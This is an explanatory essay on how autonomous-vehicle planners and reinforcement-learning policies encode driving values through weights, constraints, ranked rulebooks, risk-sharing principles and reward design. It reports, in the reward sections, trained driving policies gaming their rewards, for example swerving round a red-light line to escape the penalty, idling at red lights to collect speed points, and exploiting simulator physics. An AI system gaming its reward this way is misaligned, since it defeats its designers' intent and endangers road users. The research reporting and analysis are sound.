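Here *e*(*i*) is the car's distance from the desired path at point *i*, δ(*j*) is the steering angle at step *j*, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are weights. Raising *C*₂ relative to *C*₁ makes the steering gentler but lets the car stray a little from the path, and raising *C*₁ does the opposite. Engineers can add driving values as further terms.

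### A van in the lane

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane, next to a solid centre line, and someone is unloading it. Nothing is coming the other way. The engineers want the car to keep at least 1.5 metres from any person. The car has three options.

| Option | Delay | Missing clearance | Crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the van leaves | 300 seconds | None | No |
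| Squeeze past within the lane | None | 1 metre | No |
| Cross the line and pass wide | None | None | Yes |

With a weighted sum, the engineers might set penalties of 1 point per second of delay, 100 per metre of missing clearance and 20 for crossing the line. Waiting then scores 300 points, squeezing past 100 and crossing 20, so the car crosses, as most drivers would.

These weights make one line crossing as bad as 20 seconds of delay or 20 centimetres of lost clearance, wherever the car goes. If the van were leaving in 15 seconds, the car would wait, which seems fine. It seems worse that the car would also squeeze past the person with 15 centimetres too little clearance rather than cross the line into an empty lane.

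Now suppose a regulator complains that the cars cross too many solid lines, and the engineers raise the penalty for crossing one from 20 to 120. The option with the lowest total penalty is then to squeeze past the person, half a metre away. The engineers wanted the car to follow the law more closely, but their change has made it more dangerous. The penalty is easy to edit, but its effect depends on all the other weights.

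The calculation also requires knowing how long the van will stay. If the planner counts costs only over the next 10 seconds, waiting costs 10 and crossing costs 20, so the car waits. Ten seconds later the comparison is the same, and the car waits again. The engineers would have to add an estimate of the remaining delay, or a cost that grows with the time the car has waited.

If the clearance and the line are both hard constraints, the car must wait. If the van has broken down, it will be stuck there until someone tows the van away.

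Ranked rules give the same result if clearance comes first, the line second and delay third. Waiting breaks neither of the top two rules, so the length of the delay never matters. The results differ when every option breaks either the clearance rule or the line rule. Suppose the car is already moving up to the van when the person steps back into the lane, and it can no longer stop 1.5 metres short. Two hard constraints would leave no permitted trajectory, whereas under ranked rules the car steers over the line, because clearance ranks higher.

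Someone has to write an exception to end the wait, such as allowing the car to cross a solid line to pass a vehicle that has not moved for 30 seconds, provided it can see that the other lane is clear for long enough. Crossing then breaks no rule, and the car chooses it because it is quicker. But the car must be able to tell a parked van from the last van in a queue at a red light.

Weighted sums also rule out some reasonable compromises whatever the weights, as Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*. Suppose a car picks the option with the lowest weighted total. Driving past at normal speed scores 0 for delay and 10 for risk, waiting scores 10 and 0, and creeping past scores 6 and 6. If the two weights add up to 1, creeping always totals 6, while the lower of the other two totals is never more than 5,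 so the car will never creep past. The engineers can fix this by changing the scores. If they square them, creeping totals 36 and, with equal weights, each of the other two options totals 50.

### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

Gerdes and Thornton connect these forms to moral philosophy by proposing to write duties as constraints and consequences as costs. In deontological theories, whether an act is right depends on whether it follows a rule or duty, while in consequentialist theories it depends on the act's results. If avoiding collisions is a constraint, no gain in comfort can justify a collision the car could have avoided.

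They advise against using an enormous cost for collisions to get the same effect, partly because costs of very different sizes can make the calculation unstable, so that the steering changes abruptly. A huge cost also obscures the fact that avoiding collisions is a matter of priority.

They suggest three ranked duties for the car, which are to avoid hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, then another vehicle, then any other object. The duties concern collisions rather than injuries because a car's sensors provide too little information to predict who would be hurt and how badly. Minimising injuries can also have perverse results. In an example they take from the engineer Noah Goodall, a car hits a motorcyclist with a helmet instead of one without because the second is more likely to die, which punishes people for wearing helmets.

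Constraints no longer match duties when the car can't satisfy them all. To handle this, engineers usually add a "slack" to each constraint, an amount by which the car may break it for a very high penalty. The car then treats its duties as absolute until they conflict, when it weighs them against each other. Gerdes and Thornton accept this and call the result a hybrid. But deontologists and consequentialists disagree about whether duties may be weighed in a conflict, so engineers who add slack are taking a side in that dispute.

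Traffic law is also a poor fit for hard constraints. Gerdes and Thornton argue that a ban on crossing a double yellow line should be a cost, even though it looks like a duty. People roll through stop signs, drive slightly over the limit, and cross the line to get round a double-parked car. In their simulations, a car with hard constraints on the lane boundaries stopped behind an obstacle and stayed there, which extended the obstruction for everyone behind. With softer boundaries, it could pass on the left where overtaking was allowed, or use the hard shoulder where the oncoming lane was too dangerous.

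This argument is good for blocked lanes but poor for traffic law in general. A penalty small enough to let the car pass a van blocking its lane could also let it repeatedly roll through stop signs to save a few seconds. An exception that applies only to blocked lanes avoids this problem.

Whether a rule is written as a cost or a constraint doesn't determine which ethical theory it reflects either. A 20-point cost for crossing a line penalises the breach even when it has no bad consequences, so it is closer to a duty. A consequentialist might support a hard constraint on collisions because it saves the most lives. A constraint also differs from a duty in that it only limits where the car goes, whereas a duty can depend on someone's reasons for acting.

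Neither theory provides the weights. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, a Stanford thesis, uses the same mapping and adds virtue ethics, as Gerdes and Thornton had similarly suggested. An automated taxi might give more weight to comfort, as a good chauffeur would, and an automated ambulance might keep further away from pedestrians. Virtue ethics can help decide whether to raise or lower a weight, but not by how much.

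### Rulebooks

nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, ranked its cars' rules in what it called a rulebook. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, define a rule as a function that gives every possible outcome a number. Zero means that the car complied, and a higher number means a worse violation. No outcome counts as impossible, so the planner always has a least bad option.

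Some rules will be broken, so the score has to reflect how serious each violation is. One proposed measure for a 45 km/h speed limit multiplies the time above the limit by the largest excess. Ten seconds at 50 km/h scores 50 and four seconds at 60 km/h scores 60, so the car chooses the lower-scoring violation, which is longer but milder. A measure that counted only the time would give the opposite result.

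A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked relative to each other, so a regulator might set the most important priorities and let each manufacturer choose the rest. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a stationary vehicle in the lane. Their rule against being blocked ranks highest and path length ranks lowest. The rules for staying in lane and keeping clear of obstacles fall between these, with no order set between the two. They tried both orders with the planner for a Renault Zoe research car. The planned path crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked higher, but stayed in lane and passed too close to the stationary vehicle when lane-keeping ranked higher.

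Ranking blockage first keeps the car from waiting forever, but it is the wrong order when there is a person beside the van. If oncoming traffic filled the other lane, the car would squeeze past the person, because avoiding blockage ranks above clearance. A better order is clearance, blockage, the line, then delay. With this order, the car crosses the line when the other lane is free and otherwise waits.

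Another of their experiments tested the effect of ranking collisions by fault. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when the planner received false data showing two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. When all collisions counted equally, the planner chose to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above those caused by others, the planner kept the car in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

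Staying in lane may be right, but with fault ranked strictly first, the car would avoid being at fault however much that raised the impact speed. The collision was unavoidable only because the experiment limited braking to 3.5 m/s². At 8 m/s², the car would have stopped in under six metres. In a real planner, a braking limit chosen for comfort could therefore make a crash "unavoidable", unless the rulebook ranks that limit below the collision rules.

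nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore in full, including not scaring farm animals, would take about 200, in about a dozen ranked groups. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs, far too many to rank one by one, while twelve groups make only 66. But the rules within a group still need something to settle conflicts between them, and a weighted sum is one of the methods allowed. In a test with a lane change near a junction, changing one weight inside a group changed the planned path.

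The paper also proves that adding a rule at the bottom of the ranking never reverses an existing preference between two outcomes, but adding one higher up can. Anyone who inserts a new safety rule near the top therefore has to recheck everything below it.

### Turning a ranking into one number

The direct way to apply ranked rules is to find the trajectories that do best on the top rule, then the best of those on the next rule, and so on. With a dozen groups of rules, the planner may have to solve a dozen optimisation problems at every time step. Finding weights that reproduce the ranking would be quicker, because the planner would then have only one problem to solve.

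In the van example, the car waits, as the ranking requires, only if crossing the line and squeezing past each cost more than 300. If the van stays for 3,000 seconds, each must cost more than 3,000, and if there is no limit on the delay, no fixed cost is high enough. Halder and colleagues note that weights equivalent to a ranking do not exist in general, although researchers have found them for special cases, such as rules that are simply met or broken. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) concerns weights for one well-behaved class of problems, and it cites a planner from July 2026 that applies a rulebook in real time. *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) instead uses a method that approaches the ranking gradually. In its examples, the method found decisions that satisfied as many of the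 important rules as possible, even where other approaches failed.

Halder and colleagues round each violation to one of a limited number of levels and combine the levels into a single number. In decimal, for example, each rule would get a digit from 0 to 9, with the most important rule first. If the rules are clearance, line and delay, in that order, waiting behind the van might score 009, crossing the line 010 and squeezing past 900. The lowest number marks the best option under the ranking, so the planner has only one quantity to minimise.

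Rounding also provides the tie that strict rankings of risk need, since tiny differences disappear. It does this better than a rule that treats any difference below 10 centimetres as a tie. Imagine three ways past the van:

- Path A leaves the full clearance and takes 20 seconds.
- Path B is 6 centimetres short and takes 10 seconds.
- Path C is 12 centimetres short and takes no extra time.

Under the 10-centimetre rule, A and B tie on clearance, so B beats A by being quicker. C beats B for the same reason. But C is 12 centimetres worse than A on clearance, so A beats C, and the planner has no best path to choose. If the planner instead rounds down to steps of 10 centimetres, A and B tie at 0 and C scores a worse 1, so B wins because it is quicker than A.

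The rules use signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It can express "after leaving the lane, eventually return to it", which is hard to capture as a condition on a single moment. In one example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. The trajectory that makes the most progress never returns to the original lane, so the planner should prefer one that makes similar progress and does return.

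The language also measures how badly a trajectory breaks a rule. A common measure considers only the worst moment, so passing half a metre from a cyclist for a tenth of a second counts the same as driving alongside the cyclist at that distance for ten seconds. Halder and colleagues propose a measure that combines the size and duration of a violation, and they report that their method works in complex simulated driving scenarios. They also cite user studies that cast doubt on whether people can interpret such formulas. A regulator would probably need a plain-language version, and someone would have to check that it matched the formula.

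### Sharing out the risk

Ranked rules can also determine who is exposed to risk. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes a planner, built by Wang and colleagues in 2020, that ranks road users by priority and reduces their collision risk in that order. If pedestrians come first and the planner compares risks exactly, it would choose a path with a one in ten chance of a head-on crash over one with a one in 100,000 chance of bruising a pedestrian. Rounding the risks would help here too, but someone must choose how coarsely to round.

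Geisslinger and colleagues designed their planner to distribute risk fairly, using a mixture of limits, levels and weights. They define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends mainly on how much the collision changes a person's speed. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. The planner estimates serious injury from this change in speed, using American crash data and separate models for people inside and outside vehicles. It ignores age and gender, in line with Germany's rule 9.

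The planner sorts trajectories into four levels of validity and always takes one from the highest level available. One test for the top level is whether the trajectory stays within a maximum acceptable risk. For example, if overtaking a group of cyclists exceeds the limit and staying behind them does not, the car stays behind. The planner compares valid trajectories by a cost that includes risk, comfort and progress. If no trajectory is valid, it compares them by risk alone.

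A limit on each manoeuvre does not cap the total expected harm, however. If the limit is one in 100,000, and 1,000 cars each make 100 manoeuvres a day exactly at that limit, the expected harm adds up to one collision of the worst kind every day.

The risk part of the cost combines four principles:

- **Least total risk:** the average risk across all road users.
- **Equality:** the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
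- **Protecting the worst-off:** the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, whatever its probability. Because this would let very unlikely collisions dominate, the planner raises the harm to a power, which shrinks it. With a power of 10, a harm of 0.9 becomes 0.35 and a harm of 0.5 becomes 0.001.
- **Responsibility:** a discount on the risk to people who helped to create it, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

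Giving equality too much weight can do harm. Suppose one trajectory gives a cyclist a risk of 4 in 1,000 and an oncoming driver a risk of 1 in 1,000. The average is 2.5 and the difference is 3, so with equal weights the cost is 5.5. Another trajectory leaves the cyclist's risk at 4 but raises the driver's to 3. The average is now 3.5 and the difference is 1, so the cost is 4.5. If nothing else differs, the planner chooses the second trajectory, which triples the driver's risk without reducing the cyclist's.

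Philosophers call this levelling down, a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. In these formulas it happens whenever equality has more than half the weight of average risk, however many people are involved. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their simulations. The fix is simple, but the problem isn't apparent from the names of the principles.

The responsibility discount is more contentious. They argue that it is fair and discourages pedestrians from stepping out in front of a car, counting on it to stop. But a child who runs into the road also breaks the rules, and a planner that ignores age would discount her risk as it would a reckless adult's. They acknowledge a similar case, in which someone runs into the road to escape a pursuer.

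The planner was tested in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others written to be dangerous. It was compared with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, those under the ethical planner were much lower than under the selfish one for other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, and similar for its own car.

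This is encouraging because it suggests that a planner can protect cyclists without adding much risk for passengers. But the planner itself estimated these risks. In the crashes that happened in the simulation, total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The test also left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users never reacted to the car.

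### Where the numbers come from

A planner that compares options by risk has to estimate how severe and how likely each outcome is. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) gives an example in which a bus swerves into a car's lane on a bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or brake and hit the bus head-on, which is moderately severe. It can also try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus corrects its course and causes a severe one if it doesn't. For each option, the planner multiplies the severity of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

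If a severe crash counts as 10 and a moderate one as 4, squeezing past is the best choice only if the bus has more than a 60 per cent chance of correcting. If a moderate crash counts as 8 instead, a chance above 20 per cent is enough. The choice therefore depends as much on the severity scores as on the prediction. Goodall considers estimating the probabilities the hardest part technically and scoring the severities the hardest part morally, since someone has to put death, injury and property damage on one scale.

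The probabilities are often more accurate in research than they would be on the road. Li and Okhrin, who reuse the risk formulas from Geisslinger's planner, predict the movements of other vehicles with a neural network. For pedestrians and cyclists, whom the calculation is supposed to protect, they take the path each person followed in the recording and add random noise. A car in traffic can't know that path in advance.

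If a car underestimates the chance that a cyclist will swerve, it can pass too close even when its planner applies every weight and limit correctly. Engineers can add a margin, for instance by tripling every estimated risk before comparing it with the limit. But if the margin is too large, the car can't move in busy traffic.

Someone also has to choose the weights and the ranking. Censi and colleagues think safety and liability priorities should be set in national or global regulations after public debate, not by engineers. Geisslinger and colleagues leave both their weights and their maximum acceptable risk open, and hope for a social consensus informed by user studies.

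Few people could say how much weight equality should have against average risk, but they could say how long a car should wait behind a van before crossing a solid line, or how much clearance it may give up to avoid crossing. Engineers can calculate weights from such answers and check them for consistency. If someone considers a line crossing as bad as 20 seconds of delay, and also as bad as losing 5 centimetres of clearance, then they should be willing to wait 20 seconds to save those 5 centimetres. If they would wait a minute instead, no single set of weights fits their answers.

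Geisslinger and colleagues also want to let individual users choose, which seems harmless for comfort and travel time. But they cite research showing that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the harm to others, and a setting for how risk is shared would let the passenger decide how much danger a cyclist must accept. Tesla's adjustable speed margin in Europe raised the same problem, and regulators limited the setting in response.

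## Reinforcement learning: putting a price or a limit on bad driving

A planner with a written cost function applies it on the road each time it compares trajectories. Reinforcement learning uses the reward during training, and the finished car runs only the resulting policy. If training went badly or the reward had a loophole, the car can drive in ways that nobody would predict from reading the reward.

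### Return and discount

The return is the sum of the rewards from one drive. Traffic varies, so training aims to raise the expected return, which is the average over many drives. Li and Okhrin write it as:

*J*(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) ]

Here *R* is the reward for taking action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ and ending in state *s*ₜ₊₁, and E means the average over drives with policy π. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the car makes ten decisions a second and γ is 0.99, a penalty one second ahead counts for 90 per cent of its full size, one ten seconds ahead for 37 per cent, and one a minute ahead for 0.2 per cent. Training with this discount does little to keep the car out of a lane that will force it to cut in on someone a minute later.

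Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They note that a task that ends, such as a drive, should generally be defined by an undiscounted sum of rewards, but that nearly all the papers discounted later rewards because it helps training. Discounting can change how the car drives, as the stop sign example will show.

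### A training run, step by step

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use one in a real car. They used self-play, in which copies of the same policy control all the moving vehicles. Training repeats these steps:

1. The simulator picks a 200-metre square of the city and places 32 vehicles in it, from bicycles to buses, along with obstacles and pedestrians. Each vehicle gets up to eight waypoints to reach.
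2. Ten times a second, the policy receives each vehicle's state, including nearby objects, lanes and traffic lights, and chooses a steering angle and an acceleration.
3. The simulator moves everything and calculates each vehicle's reward. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25 points, while collisions, leaving the road and crossing the line at a red light lose points.
4. Part of the network, called the critic, estimates the return to expect from each state. If an action led to a better return than the critic expected, training makes that action more probable, and if it led to a worse one, less probable. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), keeps each change small.
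5. The program discards the data and collects more with the updated policy.

One of their policies trained on 630 years of simulated driving, none of it by humans, in about ten days on a single graphics processor. Training therefore gives the policy no incentive to follow a traffic rule unless the reward includes the rule or following it helps the car avoid crashes and reach its waypoints.

### Sparse and dense rewards

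A sparse reward is given rarely, for example only when the car arrives or crashes. It leaves the policy free to find a good way of driving, but the policy learns little from it early in training. A policy that never arrives never earns the reward for arriving, and a crash after ten minutes could be due to any of 6,000 decisions. A dense reward gives points at every step for signs of good driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane, so the policy can start improving at once.

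Those signs can be misleading. Knox and colleagues found that at least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded behaviour that usually goes with good driving instead of the outcomes people want. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving erratically. Another kept a simulated racing car in the centre of the track, which its designers admitted prevented it from taking the best racing line. Engineers call this practice reward shaping. Knox and colleagues recommend defining shaping rewards separately from the true reward and using methods that provably leave the best policy unchanged.

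*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes a stranger result with a popular dense reward from an earlier system, Roach. The reward gives points for driving at the right speed, which written rules calculate at every step. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a stationary car collects points for as long as the light stays red. In the CARLA simulator, lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Some policies learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. Many stopped doing this later in training but still approached green lights unusually slowly.

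Their own system, CaRL, uses a much simpler reward:

*r*ₜ = *RC*ₜ × Π *p*ₜ − *T*

*RC*ₜ is the percentage of the route the car completes in that step. Each *p*ₜ is a factor that equals 1 unless the car is breaking a soft rule, such as the speed limit, which lowers it below 1. A major infraction, such as a collision, ends the drive. *T* is an extra one-point penalty for drives that end because the car collided or ran a red light. The whole route is worth 100 points, so a car earns nothing by waiting.

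With the usual batch size (the amount of experience used for each update), the dense reward produced better driving, scoring 34 out of 100 on the CARLA test against 21 for the simple one. With batches four times larger, the simple reward's score rose to 38, while the dense reward's fell to 2 because the policy learned not to drive at all on many routes. Larger batches matter because they let many simulators collect experience in parallel. After 300 million steps, CaRL scored 64.

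A sparser reward can therefore work if there is enough experience. A planner with written rules scored higher on the same test, with 73, but it had advance information about the test scenarios that no real car would have. Another rule-based planner, without that advantage, also scored slightly higher in a second simulator, nuPlan, with 92.1 against 90.6 when the other traffic reacted to the car.

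CaRL ends the drive if the car runs a red light, so the car gains nothing by crossing because it can't collect any points on the other side. A soft penalty only multiplies the car's points by a factor below 1, so breaking a rule can still be worthwhile. If the factor for speeding is 0.8 and the car drives 50 per cent over the limit, it earns 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as many points per second as it would at the limit. Without a discount on future points, speeding would still be a mistake, since the car loses a fifth of the points for that stretch and gains only time. With a strong discount, earning points faster can outweigh that loss. To remove this advantage whatever the discount, the factor would have to be below 0.67 at that speed and below 0.5 at double the limit.

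### The price of a full stop

Suppose again that a full stop takes three seconds longer than rolling through and each second is worth one point. The best policy stops only if the expected penalty for rolling is more than three points. With a penalty of four points, the car stops. It goes back to rolling after any of these changes:

- The company raises the value of time to two points a second because passengers complain about slow trips. Stopping now costs six points.
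- The simulator's check for rolling stops misses one in three. The expected penalty falls to 2.7 points.
- The car reaches a junction where stopping means missing a gap in traffic and waiting another eight seconds. Stopping there costs 11 points.

When a driving value is given a weight, the policy follows it only while it is worth more than whatever it competes with. A car can therefore start rolling through stop signs without anyone having decided that they matter less. The switch is abrupt. With a penalty of 2.9 points, the best policy rolls through every clear junction, but with 3.1 points it stops at all of them.

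The expected penalty also includes the risk of a crash. Suppose the penalty for a crash is 10,000 points. If rolling through an empty junction raises the chance of a crash by one in 100,000, it adds only 0.1 points to the expected penalty. If another car is coming and the chance rises by one in 1,000, it adds ten points, and the policy stops the car even without a rule about stop signs.

Sisask and colleagues observed much the same behaviour. Their map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, so they did not penalise crossing either kind of line. They tested a policy in CARLA and watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 per cent of these, the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24 per cent, it stopped for traffic, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

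They also staged 63 encounters between a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but in 59 per cent of cases the vehicle on the main road gave way, although it had priority. When they repeated the test with the stop lines hidden from the policy, only one outcome changed. The policy had learned to avoid crashes without learning who should go first. All the vehicles in the test were driven by copies of the policy, whereas a human driver on the main road would not expect to have to give way.

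The discount also affects how much reward a car loses by stopping. CaRL's reward has no term for speed, and Jaeger and colleagues rely on the discount to create urgency. Without a discount, a car on a fixed route would lose nothing by stopping, because it could still earn the same points after the junction. If a car on a long route earns one point a second and makes ten decisions a second, a three-second stop delays all its later points by 30 steps. The delay reduces its discounted reward by about 2.6 points if γ is 0.99, but only about one point if γ is 0.9. With a two-point penalty for rolling through the stop sign, the car would roll in the first case and stop in the second. An engineer who adjusts γ to make training faster could therefore change whether the car obeys stop signs.

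### A limit instead of a price

Designers who don't want to guess the right penalty can set a limit on violations. Constrained reinforcement learning maximises the expected return *J*(π) on the condition that an expected cost *D*(π), such as the number of violations, stays at or below a limit η. Li and Okhrin use a standard way to solve this, which turns the limit into an adjustable price:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of *J*(π) − λ(*D*(π) − η)

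The number λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Training raises it while violations exceed the limit and lowers it while they are below.

Suppose the policy rolls through a share *q* of stop signs, saves three points each time, and has a limit of 1 in 100. For each sign, the expression becomes 3*q* − λ(*q* − 0.01), or (3 − λ)*q* + 0.01λ. The best policy always rolls if λ is less than 3 and never rolls if λ is more than 3. The multiplier therefore settles around 3, where rolling and stopping are equally good and the policy can roll through exactly 1 per cent of signs. If the company doubles the value of time, λ rises to about 6 and the violation rate stays the same, whereas a fixed penalty of four points would no longer outweigh the time saved by rolling.

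But a limit of 1 in 100 allows 10,000 violations in a million stops, and it applies only to the average, so the policy can commit those violations wherever they save the most time. If stopping adds 20 seconds at the busiest 1 per cent of junctions and three seconds everywhere else, the best policy rolls through the busiest junctions and stops at all the others, unless the crash penalty outweighs the time saved. Compliance across the fleet would then be 99 per cent, even though no car stopped at the busiest junctions.

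Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 still allows ten violations in a million stops. It also makes training harder. A policy exactly at that limit has a 37 per cent chance of producing no violations in 100,000 simulated stops, which gives the program little information for adjusting λ. Any limit also applies only to the junctions in the simulator, and a real city may have more hidden signs. Preventing a particular violation requires checking the particular action, as the filters covered later do.

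### Rewards that prefer a crash to staying parked

Neither a penalty nor a limit helps if the reward ranks outcomes wrongly. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for finding such faults before anyone trains a policy. One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards for which Knox and colleagues could calculate both totals gave the crash a higher score.

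Another check is to calculate how often a policy could crash before staying parked would score better. Suppose a successful 10 km trip scores 100 points and a trip that crashes halfway scores −900. Nine successes then cancel out one crash, so driving scores better than staying parked for any policy that averages more than 95 km per crash. To raise that threshold to 829,000 km, roughly the American average between crashes reported to the police, a crash would have to score about −8.3 million.

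Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver and still count as acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes hardly matter, but that doesn't justify the leniency of the other eight.

A possible defence of small crash penalties is that a huge one would teach a policy early in training never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this could happen and suggest starting with a small penalty, then raising it to its true value as the policy improves. This seems right, since the penalty that helps a policy learn needn't be the one that describes acceptable driving. The same numbers that determine whether a car sets off also determine whether it slows down in fog.

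The faults probably survived because of how people designed the rewards. All eight research teams that described their process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained policy drove well enough. This approach can miss a loophole that a policy exploits only after longer training or on different roads. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no complete method for validating rewards apart from these manual checks, and reports that it is impractical to check by hand whether a driving reward encourages unwanted behaviour.

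### Driving around the penalty

Reward hacking means collecting reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Sisask and colleagues represent a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalise any vehicle that touches the line. In some of their tests, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and entered the junction on red without a penalty. They estimate that this accounts for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. A limit on violations would not have helped, because the simulator did not record these manoeuvres as violations.

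Most of the other violations occurred because the training simulator and CARLA define a violation differently. In about 84 per cent of cases, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red. The training simulator allows this, but CARLA counts it as a violation if the car has not yet fully entered the junction.

They suggest closing this loophole with an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. Other values are harder to write down. For example, the researchers have not yet found a general way for software to determine whether a vehicle gave way at a line. Learning from human driving or human judgements may work better for such values.

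Policies can also exploit the simulator's physics. In early experiments, cars took sharp bends at speeds impossible on a real road. The policy learned to slow down only after the researchers limited the tyres' grip.

### One policy with many driving styles

The largest published test of self-play for driving used GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in the simulator for 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. They estimate a cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 for the whole run.

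The reward favours reaching goals, avoiding collisions and staying aligned with the lane, and it penalises harsh movements and running red lights or stop signs. Each simulated road user gets its own random weights for these terms, and the policy receives those weights as part of its input. The same network therefore learns to drive cautiously with one set of weights and to run red lights with another, and in a few cases to drive against the traffic. It doesn't receive other road users' weights, so it also has to cope with neighbours whose driving style is unknown.

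An engineer can change the driving style without retraining the policy, by changing its input. If the engineer lowers the weight on red lights, the policy becomes more likely to run them. This removes one of the main drawbacks of reinforcement learning, at least for values that already have a weight. But how well a setting works depends on how well the policy learned to respond to it, so someone still has to test each setting.

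Sisask and colleagues measured how their policy responded to similar weights. A vehicle with a red-light weight of 1 loses as much reward by crossing a red light as it earns from four waypoints, or about 20 seconds of driving. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty equals only about two seconds of driving, so the vehicle gets more reward by running the light whenever the wait would be much longer. Vehicles with a low weight on leaving the road did so more often, but raising that weight above 0.25 brought no further improvement. This fits the stop-sign calculation, in which increasing a penalty has no further effect once it is high enough.

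Collisions also depended on the other driver. Vehicles with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49 per cent of collisions, although random pairing would put at least one such vehicle in only 19 per cent of encounters. The second vehicle's collision weight made little difference. Even if a fleet operator makes its own cars very careful, they can still crash with careless drivers.

GIGAFLOW's policy beat the previous best systems on three standard driving tests without training on any of them. In its own simulator, where the same policy controlled every road user and was set to prioritise safety, it drove more than three million kilometres between incidents. That is over three times the average distance Americans drive between crashes reported to the police, but the comparison is weak because human drivers also share the road with less cautious people. The tests also reflect different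 values. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as a collision, while nuPlan doesn't penalise it at all, so a good average score is weak evidence that the car obeys red lights.

An attempt in Tartu to reproduce this approach shows that its results depend heavily on the details of the implementation. Of the two Tartu policies, the one that obeyed red lights better scored 30 out of 100 on one set of CARLA routes, while GIGAFLOW's policy scored 93. The Tartu networks were a tenth of the size of GIGAFLOW's and trained on a different map, and the researchers couldn't explain why GIGAFLOW's policy ran so few red lights when its penalty seemed very similar to theirs.

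*SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may also behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with humans. Adding a little human driving data may help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found that 30 minutes of such data cut at-fault collisions from 29 to 17 per cent in one comparison with 100 training maps.

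### An ethical limit on risk

Li and Okhrin's system, EthicAR, combines a reward for ordinary driving with a limit on the risk to everyone on the road. It has two levels. At the decision level, a trained policy receives the positions and speeds of the eight nearest vehicles and the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists. It chooses a target speed, a target sideways position and how long to take to reach them, up to two seconds. The execution level, which is ordinary written code rather than learned, turns these targets into a smooth path, then steers and accelerates to follow it.

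The ordinary reward gives 25 points for arriving and takes away 15 for leaving the road, 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The car also earns up to 0.7 points a step for keeping to its desired speed. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, as in the simulator, the car can earn back the penalty for hitting a pedestrian in just over two seconds. By Knox's test, a car that crashes halfway would also score higher than one that stays parked. Protecting people therefore depends mostly on the limit on risk.

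To calculate the risk, the program compares the car's planned path with the predicted path of each road user. It checks whether their outlines overlap at any step. If they do, it measures the distance *D* between their centres in standard deviations of the prediction, and sets the collision probability to e^(−*D*²/2). At two standard deviations, the probability is about 14 per cent. The program multiplies the probability by the expected harm, as Geisslinger's planner does, and keeps the highest value along the path.

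This makes the calculation fast, but the probability is zero whenever the outlines don't overlap, so passing a cyclist with 20 centimetres to spare counts as no risk. The harm formula also lacks the separate models that Geisslinger's planner had for people inside and outside vehicles.

The cost then gives equal weight to three of Geisslinger's principles (least total risk, equality and protecting the worst-off), so it can level down in the same way. A "selfish" version counts only the risk to the car itself. Training keeps the expected total cost below a limit of 0.6, 0.75 or 1.0.

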